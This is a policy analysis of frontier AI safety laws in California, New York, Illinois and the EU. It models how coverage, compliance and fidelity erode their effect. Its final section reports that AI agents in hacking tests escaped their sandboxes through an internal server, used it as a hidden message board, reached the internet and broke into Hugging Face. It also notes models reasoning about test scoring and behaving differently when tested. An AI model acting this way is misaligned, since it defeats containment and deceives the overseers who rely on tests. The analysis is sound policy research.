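# Whether frontier AI safety measures keep their ideal effect once deployed in practice

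## What separates a measure's ideal effect from its effect in practice

Frontier AI safety measures are the rules and practices companies and governments use to try to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing large-scale harm. Some began as voluntary promises by frontier developers, the companies that train these models. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written versions of them into law. Supporters usually defend a measure by its ideal effect, which is how much it would reduce risk if it covered everyone it should, they all complied fully, and a capable body checked them. Its realised effect is how much it reduces risk given how legislators wrote it, how companies follow it and how officials enforce it.

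A reporting law's effect in practice depends on which incidents meet its threshold. California law obliges frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official of the emergency office told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On the state's reading, then, OpenAI did not have to report this serious incident to the state, even though the law was in force. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had found the legal position less clear, though they too thought that the law arguably required no report.

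### The measures and the laws

A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model crosses a threshold. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack unaided. Incident reporting requires a developer to report serious incidents to the authorities within a fixed time. An independent audit is a check by an outside body of a developer's practices against the law or the developer's own framework. A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Legislators use it as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure.

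California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same template but normally requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Signatories to a voluntary Code of Practice commit to the measures it sets out.

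The three state laws share most of their definitions. A model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found broad agreement that developers should write and publish a framework, assess risks and mitigate them. The nine differ much more on which models and harms they cover.

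### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine calls a treatment's ideal effect its efficacy and its effect in practice its effectiveness. Efficacy is the effect under trial conditions, where researchers select suitable patients, staff remind them to take each dose and specialists watch for trouble. Effectiveness is the effect in ordinary care, where patients have other illnesses, skip doses and see a hurried doctor. For example, fewer than one in a hundred women who take the contraceptive pill perfectly become pregnant in a year, compared with several in a hundred who take the same pill as people usually do.

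The distinction matters most when someone has to choose between treatments, because the one that works better under ideal conditions can work worse in practice. Suppose one drug prevents 90% of attacks in patients who keep to a strict schedule, but only 30% of patients do. A second drug prevents 50% of attacks when taken properly, and 80% of patients take it properly because it is simpler. If neither drug helps the other patients, the first prevents 27% of attacks across all patients and the second prevents 40%. A doctor who read only the trial results would prescribe the worse drug. A policy analyst could make the same mistake by ranking a strict licensing regime above a modest reporting rule based on what each would do if it worked.

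The ideal effect of a frontier AI policy is harder to establish than that of a drug. Trials measure a drug's efficacy before doctors prescribe it, but nobody has run a trial of a frontier AI law, and the disasters these laws address are too rare to measure a law's effect by counting them. The ideal effect of an audit or a framework is therefore an assumption based on theory and expert judgement.

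Transparency laws also reduce risk indirectly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. These disclosures lower risk only if someone learns from them and acts.

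### A decomposition

A simple formula keeps the different sources of loss apart:

```
realised reduction = baseline risk × ideal effect × coverage
                     × compliance × fidelity − added risk
```

Baseline risk is the probability of the harm without the measure, and the ideal effect is expressed as a fraction of that probability. Coverage is the share of the relevant risk that falls within the rule's scope and definitions. Compliance is how fully the developers responsible for that covered risk follow the rule. Fidelity is the share of the ideal effect that remains when real staff carry out the measure with real tools and deadlines. Added risk is any new danger the measure creates.

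In an invented example, the baseline risk of some catastrophe is 10%, and the measure would ideally halve it, a cut of 5 percentage points. Coverage of 0.6 reduces the cut to 3 points, compliance of 0.7 reduces it to 2.1, and fidelity of 0.6 reduces it to 1.26. The risk falls to 8.74% instead of 5%.

The losses from the three factors in this example compound, so together they leave only a quarter of the ideal effect, even though none of the factors is very low. Perfect compliance alone would raise the cut from 1.26 points to 1.8, while either full coverage or perfect fidelity alone would raise it to 2.1. A government that works only on compliance may therefore be choosing the factor that can add the least.

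Added risk of 1.26 points would cancel the whole benefit. One plausible source is false assurance, meaning unwarranted confidence after a developer passes a check that missed the danger. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar worry in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Another source is perverse incentives. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has a reason to assess less if it must report only what its risk assessments find and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments.

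In incident reporting, the factors apply in sequence. An event must first fall within the legal definition (coverage). The developer must then notice it and file on time (compliance). Finally, the report must contain enough detail to learn from and reach someone with the skill and authority to respond (fidelity). Arnold and Llerena find weaknesses at the start of this sequence and also at the end, where existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Some of these laws also restrict what a state may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. They argue that if the information sits in an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little benefit.

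How many models a law covers can depend on a single technical threshold. Using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ training operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ covers only the first three. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covers about eighteen, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models as well. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so the true number above 10²⁶ is probably larger than three. These counts also don't show how much of the risk each law covers, because the three largest models might carry most of the danger, or a small specialised model might carry more than any of them.

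### Weighting by risk

The same problem affects compliance. If a developer carrying 20% of the risk complies with a law and another carrying 80% ignores it, compliance is 50% by headcount but 20% by risk. With a baseline of 10%, an ideal effect of 0.5 and no other losses, using the headcount figure gives a cut of 2.5 points, when the real cut is 1 point.

Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose two developers each account for half of the risk, and the careful one scores 0.9 on both compliance and fidelity while the careless one scores 0.1 on both. Each factor then averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.25. Multiplying the two scores for each developer before averaging gives (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2, or 0.41. The difference of 0.16 is the covariance of the two factors, which the product of the averages omits. It is positive because the developer with better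 compliance also has better fidelity.

The general form is therefore a sum over developers, in which *w* is a developer's share of the risk and *c*, *k* and *f* are its own coverage, compliance and fidelity:

```
realised reduction = baseline risk × ideal effect
                     × Σ (w × c × k × f) − added risk
```

The short formula gives the same answer if the analyst weights every factor by risk, measures compliance over the covered risk only, and measures fidelity over the part of the covered risk where developers complied. In the last example, fidelity measured this way is 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 is again 0.41.

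Evidence rarely comes in that form. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index in which three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, but this counts firms, not the share of risk that testing reaches. It is hard to say which way such counts err. They understate that share if the firms that test most also build the most capable models, and overstate it if the danger comes mainly from a developer with a thin safety staff that is hurrying to catch up.

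### Bad design, disobedience and missing checks

People often say that a law "failed" without saying how, but the right fix depends on whether the drafters designed the rule badly, companies don't follow it, or companies follow it but nobody enforces or checks it.

On the state's reading, the Hugging Face case is a failure of the law's design. SB 53 already allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but larger fines would have changed nothing because a company that owes no report commits no violation by staying silent. Only a change to the law's text would help, and OpenAI itself asked for one. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a company statement proposing that the law require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls.

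Some people defend narrow rules. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that by choosing disclosure and incident reports over technical mandates or approval before release, California left room for experiment and tied its rules to demonstrated risks. This is a reasonable argument against technical mandates but a weaker one for a narrow duty to report, since a brief report takes a company little effort and is one way to demonstrate a risk. Arnold and Llerena likewise argue that a definition based on deception or increased catastrophic risk requires in advance the information that the report should produce.

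A measure can also fail because a developer disobeys it. A developer that discovered a reportable incident and did not report it within fifteen days would be breaking a rule that was adequate for the case, and penalties might deter the next violation. A subtler version is to comply only on paper. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists what an SB 53 framework must address, including assessments before deployment, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the response to incidents. A company could write a paragraph on each of these topics without committing to anything that would delay a release.

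When nobody checks, outsiders cannot tell honest developers from negligent ones. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark shows that the legislators responsible for overseeing the law could not tell whether developers were complying, though it is not evidence that anyone broke the law. California requires no independent audit. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's permission and, Mission Local reports, agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois audit as a step from self-reporting by developers to independent verification.

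However, audits cannot repair a bad definition, because an auditor checks a company's conduct against written requirements. Illinois defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California. If an auditor in Illinois found that a developer had failed to report a similar break-in, the auditor would have no firmer ground for calling that failure a violation. The developer could pass the audit, which might reassure people who still had good reason to worry.

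### Which evidence bears on which factor

No available evidence measures the baseline risk, and each kind bears on only some of the other factors.

| Kind of evidence | What it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of regulation and incentives | The direction in which compliance, fidelity and added risk will move | The size of the movement |
| Experiments on tests and safeguards; incident records | Fidelity, and gaps in coverage | Incidents that nobody detected or disclosed |
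| Scores of voluntary promises | Compliance, mostly formal and by headcount | The share of risk behind each company |
| First enforcement of the California and EU laws | Coverage and compliance under the actual texts | Stable rates, since the cases are few |
| Field experiments in other regulated industries | The causal effect of inspections, audits and penalties on compliance | Whether the result carries over to AI developers |

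## Why rules lose or gain effect when they are put into practice

Theory can explain why coverage, compliance and fidelity fall short of their ideal values, and why they sometimes recover.

### Proxies that drift from their purpose

Legal rules often rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins such as the compute threshold. The Institute for Law and AI calls it "governance misspecification" when a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, an idea it borrowed from AI research. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. The program scored higher by driving in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly and crashing into other boats, and it never finished the course.

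The proxies that laws use to define what they regulate can cover too much or too little. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. The federal Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put royalties on digital recorders but excluded copies made from computer hard drives, so a court held that the act did not cover an early MP3 player. Some error is worth accepting, as with a speed limit, which catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones but is far easier for police to enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

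The closest precedent LawAI finds for a compute threshold is the US control on supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers caught up, the Clinton administration raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85 billion. Raising the limit could account for faster machines, but by the late 1990s a buyer could also link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. A limit on each machine therefore no longer restricted much, yet the government kept limits of this kind until 2006.

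The 10²⁶-operation threshold in the state AI laws has a similar problem. As computing power gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, more developers cross the threshold and models below it become more capable. LawAI cites an image-recognition task whose training cost fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, because raising it exempts a larger number of capable models and lowering it covers a larger number of harmless ones.

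Capability gains outside pretraining make training compute a still weaker proxy for capability. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. It accounted for 90–99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o further in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than a tenth of the original compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think longer before it answered.

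SB 53 meets some of this objection. Its compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. But every operation counts equally, so a developer could spend 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 0.9 × 10²⁵ on training the model to reason, and get a gain like o1's while staying just under the threshold. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a large "teacher" model, the definition doesn't mention the compute used for the teacher. It also leaves out computation after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, question whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Such a system would escape the threshold much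 as linked computers escaped the export controls.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, so training compute can be a useful filter even if it ranks models poorly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that regulators can measure training compute early and that outsiders can verify it. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute.

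This defence works better for the EU than for California, because the European AI Office can also designate models below the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer with no model above the threshold has no duties, however capable its models are. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. US export officials have moved faster. After Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fit within the October 2022 limits, the Commerce Department announced a rule against the new versions in October 2023, and it took effect within a week.

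Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. Their example is a rule that applies to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. Officials can observe spending without deciding whether a failed training run counts towards a model's compute, or whether a modified model is a new one. The company's duties could then extend to risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as a careless insider or the theft of an algorithm.

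SB 53 already has an entity test, its revenue threshold, but applies it in addition to the compute test. Because the threshold is based on revenue, SB 53 would not require a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing to publish a safety framework, although the laboratory would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger.

A company might try to evade a spending trigger by splitting itself into smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together. But if dangerous capabilities spread to many small developers, they write, "we do not have any very good answer" for those developers' systems. Entity-based regulation is therefore the better proxy only while a few large spenders account for most of the risk.

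### When a breach pays

Whether developers perform the duties that a law gives them depends partly on what happens if they don't. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A firm that cares only about money breaks a rule when

```
G > p × S
```

where *G* is the gain from the breach, *p* the probability of a sanction and *S* its size. A government can strengthen deterrence by raising either *p* or *S*, and a large fine achieves little if nobody expects to pay it.

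A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of that revenue. The European Commission's *Article 101* puts the EU's cap at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the EU cap is $1.2 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

The firm's gain from a breach is the extra profit it brings, not total revenue, because existing products would have kept selling anyway. Suppose the firm skips a required assessment and releases a new model a week earlier. If the new model adds 5% to revenue that week and half of the increase is profit, the early release gains about $19 million.

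California considered larger penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The table applies each maximum to the $19 million gain and assumes a single violation.

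| Rule | Maximum penalty for the example firm | Probability of sanction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 53 before the amendment | $10 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 1047, first violation, model with $1 billion of training compute | $100 million | 19% |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 1.6% |

These are maximum fines, and a court or the Commission may impose less. But one course of conduct may involve several violations, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. In this example, it would take twenty violations, each certain to draw the maximum fine, to outweigh the gain. SB 53's penalty section also applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents but face no fine under that section if they don't.

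The best objection to this arithmetic is that fines are only part of *S*. Suppose customers who learned of the breach withdrew business worth $200 million in profit. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost would be $20.1 million, including the California fine, and the breach would no longer be profitable. An order to stop selling the model could cost even more. Losing a market that supplied a quarter of the firm's revenue would cost about $27 million a day. SB 53 itself authorizes injunctions only for retaliation against whistleblowers, but it preserves remedies under other laws.

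The risk to a developer's reputation deters breaches only if people find out about them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state's yearly summary of them must be anonymous. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and a lawsuit would be far more visible than these reports. The act's whistleblower protection may therefore deter breaches more than its fine does, because an employee who can safely report a breach makes every kind of sanction more likely.

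### Plans that companies write for themselves

Deterrence also requires a standard whose violation can be recognised, and SB 53 lets the company set much of that standard itself. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this approach management-based regulation in their 2003 article of that name. The government requires firms to study their own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a measurable result. For example, food-safety rules can require processors to identify where on their production lines contamination could occur.

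The approach has an advantage when firms differ, know more than the regulator, and produce results that are hard to measure. A fixed standard works well for a fire door but less well for a test of whether a model could help build a weapon, since the right test depends on the model and may be out of date within a year. A performance standard also fits badly, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that precautions were adequate.

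SB 53 specifies what a large developer's framework must cover but lets the developer choose the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer must then comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty. This makes the framework legally binding, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is far harder to breach than a promise to delay release if a model reaches a stated score.

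Publication limits this incentive somewhat. Researchers and customers can compare frameworks, and a developer that materially changes its own, even to weaken it, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

How much a required safety plan changes a company's conduct depends largely on whether the company's interests match the public's. Developers have strong commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying their model weights, so a duty to plan for security should lead to real security work. They have less reason to delay a profitable release to protect strangers from an unlikely disaster, because the company bears the whole cost of the delay but only part of the harm. In that case, an outsider needs to be able to judge the plan and object to it.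 In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) supports documentation duties but warns that at worst they become "compliance theater".

### What regulators know and whom they serve

Few people in government can judge a developer's safety plan. Developers run the tests, hold the training records and decide what to summarise. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state emergency office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions where it can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

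Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the US government lacks technical expertise and regulatory capacity in this area. In Becker's formula, low capacity reduces *p*, the probability that a breach is detected. If an agency can examine one filing in ten and its staff recognise half of the breaches in those filings, *p* is 5%, and a sanction must exceed twenty times the gain from a breach to deter it.

A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous properties would give developers an incentive to assess their models less, as Arnold and Llerena think reporting duties do. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a serious flaw, since the public now depends on developers' own research for much of what it knows about the risks. This is one reason to base the law's threshold on something like compute or spending, which a company can't avoid by assessing its models less.

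Regulators' lack of capacity may be a smaller obstacle in frontier AI than elsewhere because there are so few companies to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States, so an agency with fifty good specialists could get to know each company well. But those specialists would probably come from the same companies and might hope to return, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

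Regulatory capture occurs when an agency or a law comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Critics claim that large AI developers likewise back safety rules because they can afford to comply and their rivals can't. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) take this concern seriously in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. A fixed cost such as expert testing for biological risk may be manageable for a large firm but prohibitive for a small one.

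The claim fits SB 53 less well than it would fit a rule that applied to all developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exist to spare some firms burdensome compliance, and SB 53's revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from its heavier duties. A subtler version of the argument still holds, because the legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily created and published frameworks. The law therefore requires more change from a challenger that grows past the threshold without a framework than from the companies that helped set the practice.

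Industry can also gain by softening a rule that it can't prevent. According to the committee analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in actual harm. Both changes favoured developers. Neither proves regulatory capture, since a legislator might want a narrower law for honest reasons. A developer's public support for regulation doesn't prove it either. It is more informative to ask whom a provision burdens than who endorses it.

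### The limits of verification

Even an expert, independent agency can check only the AI development it can detect. Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues that AI development is harder to verify than any earlier technology with comparable dangers. Making a nuclear weapon takes large plants and scarce materials, which satellites, sensors and inspectors can detect. Biological weapons need less equipment, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. He sees no equivalent check for AI. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented cloud computers looks from outside like running a weather forecast, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds.

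He adds two political obstacles. States abandon agreements when compliance becomes burdensome, and AI promises military and economic advantage. Doctors, farmers, teachers and many others also benefit from the technology and would oppose lasting restraint. He concludes that a comprehensive treaty is futile and that rules that slow only Western developers could give the lead to less accountable ones.

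Koonin criticises the idea of controlling AI development worldwide, but he favours requiring US laboratories to document capabilities, safety tests and incidents and to open those records to a government body. His argument is therefore compatible with SB 53 and similar laws, though it implies a limit on what they can achieve. If 30% of the risk comes from developers beyond the reach of any such law, coverage can't exceed 0.7, however well the other developers behave.

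His weather-forecast example is less convincing at the frontier. If a leading AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations occupies 30,000 chips for about three months. That requires a data centre, a large supply of electricity and a chip order big enough for the seller to notice. This objection weakens over time, though, because the efficiency gains that erode compute thresholds also reduce the equipment needed for a given capability.

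Designers of international agreements disagree widely about how small a project inspectors would have to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a compute threshold. Those thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand. One of the four proposals would also license or monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would fit in a single rack. Inspectors might plausibly find every giant data centre, but Koonin's doubts apply fully to a search for single racks.

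Checks on models already in use show a similar divide. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control such models and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. None was adequate against a state that has advanced capabilities and runs the model itself. Verification may therefore be good enough for companies that broadly cooperate, as the California and EU laws assume they will, but still fail against the actors who worry Koonin most.

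Koonin also warns that a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could relocate or release its models openly. Relocating helps the laboratory less when its duties depend on where a model is sold, as they do under the EU's AI Act, because a developer that moves abroad still has to comply or give up European customers.

### What raises the realised effect

The same commercial incentives can extend a rule's effect beyond the place that adopted it. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how companies often follow a strict European rule everywhere when the European market is too big to abandon and making separate versions of a product costs more than following a single standard.

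Frontier AI fits this pattern in part. A developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas, so precautions taken during training protect people in both states. Once a company publishes a framework, anyone in the world can read it. Incident reports spread less easily, because a developer can file one with California and tell no other government, and California may share the report but does not have to. Companies also make separate versions of a product when doing so costs little compared with the market it opens, as Nvidia did when it redesigned chips for China. Precautions built into the model are therefore likely to spread furthest beyond the jurisdiction that requires them, and duties owed to a particular government office are likely to spread least.

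Rules can also have an effect before they come into force. A model trained this year may still be on sale when next year's law takes effect, and redoing its safety work then could cost more than doing it now. A company that expects legislation may also adopt a practice early, hoping legislators will copy it.

SB 53's history is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much the prospect of a law contributed. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks. If they did so because they expected regulation, comparing their conduct just before and just after January 2026 would understate the law's effect. If they would have done so anyway, the law's effect is limited to what it added, such as the penalty for ignoring a framework and the duty on companies that had none. A developer may also try to evade a coming law by hurrying a release to beat the starting date.

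A third source of improvement is cheaper compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate over regulating AI, argue that AI systems will increasingly do compliance work. These systems could test other models for dangerous behaviour, monitor for incidents, draft transparency reports and track changes in the law. Other compliance costs would stay high, because an AI agent can't guard the door of a data centre, some tests need human participants, and no software can shorten a mandatory six-month wait.

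By Becker's formula, using AI to lower the cost of following a rule can also improve compliance, because part of the gain from breaking the rule is the money saved. Suppose a required report costs $2 million to prepare by hand, and a company faces a 10% chance of a $1 million fine for omitting it. The expected fine of $100,000 is far too small to deter the company. If AI cuts the cost of the report to $50,000, the same expected fine is enough. Automation helps much less when the main gain from breaking a rule is an earlier release.

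O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law against the unauthorised export of models that would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test could identify such models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each. The test would have to be available to every regulated firm for at most $10,000 per model and produce a summary that a person could check.

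The proposal would cap costs for small firms as well as large ones, and it would reward whoever built the test. But when dangerous models are rare, even a test with a 1% error rate would be wrong about most of the models it flags. If 10 of 10,000 models meet the definition, the test would flag nearly all 10 along with about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flagged model in eleven would fall under the law. Sorting them out would require some of the expert labour that the trigger was supposed to avoid. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone could use the test as a training signal to build the kind of model it is meant to detect.

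Paperwork that is easy to produce may also lower fidelity. When a framework took months to write, its length and detail were some evidence of effort. An AI system can produce the same document in minutes for a company that hasn't changed its practices. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that firms using an approved compliance system might face fewer inspections or receive a rebuttable presumption that they complied. They would deny this protection to a firm that manipulated the system or gave it incomplete information, but a regulator would first have to detect the manipulation or omission.

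The hardest problem with the triggers is timing. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a rule could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. Developers who opposed the rule would also have little reason to develop those tools quickly. Such a trigger is therefore suitable only if regulation of the risk can wait, or if the legislature also sets a date by which the rule must take effect regardless of cost.

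## How safety tests and safeguards performed in real use

A developer can run every test in its safety framework and maintain every safeguard it promised, yet still achieve little of their ideal effect. A test may measure something other than the danger, or a safeguard may be switched off in the one place where the danger arises. Evidence of the first loss of fidelity comes from a randomised trial of how much AI models help beginners in a laboratory. Evidence of the second comes from a series of incidents in 2026 in which models under test broke out of their isolated environments.

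### Written tests and laboratory work

A test is valid if it measures what the tester wants to know. Much of the evidence on whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon comes from written tests, and leading models now outperform experts on several of them. But experts write the questions in technical language, so a model that answers them well may still be of little use to an amateur who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer.

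Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied how beginners perform in a real laboratory when they can ask AI models for advice. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked out the methods and chose the materials themselves, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

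The main measure, fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in keeping human cells alive in culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That gap fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

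So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The model assigns 95% probability to the range from 0.74 to 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since the internet group's success rate was 6.6%, this estimate implies a rate of about 9% with AI help, or about 15% at the top of the interval.

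These results are evidence against using a model's written test score to measure the danger from beginners who use it. If a framework required strict safeguards once a model outscored virologists on a written test, several mid-2025 models might have crossed that threshold, yet beginners who used models of that generation gained modestly at best. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

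Relaxing thresholds on this evidence would still be a mistake. Trained biologists can spot a model's errors and ask better questions, so the same model may help them much more than it helped the participants. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and the models have since improved. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial shows that a model's score on a written test can misrepresent how much it helps in practice, but it doesn't establish how large that gap is for today's models.

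The results are also a check on expert judgement, on which any assumption about a measure's ideal effect partly depends. In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that beginners' success rates would be 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well beginners would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

A more valid test also takes longer. The trial began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the participants were still working. Developers are unlikely to delay every release by eight months, so written tests will probably remain the first filter. Occasional laboratory trials can show how well a given score predicts performance in the laboratory.

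Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025. In the hacking tests that went wrong in July 2026, agents reasoned at length about how the test would score them, and that reasoning led to much of the damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A hacking test carries a risk that the biology trial didn't. The model acts by itself instead of advising a person, and the developer switches off its safeguards to find out the most it can do. The model therefore has to be isolated well enough to make up for the missing safeguards.

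To isolate the models in these tests, OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, virtual computers cut off from the company's other systems. The sandboxes were supposed to keep the models off the public internet and apart from one another. Because models often need extra software, OpenAI let them download it from an internal server with a limited internet connection. The agents, copies of a model working on tasks with software tools, used this server to get out of their sandboxes.

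The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through the server. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity around that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

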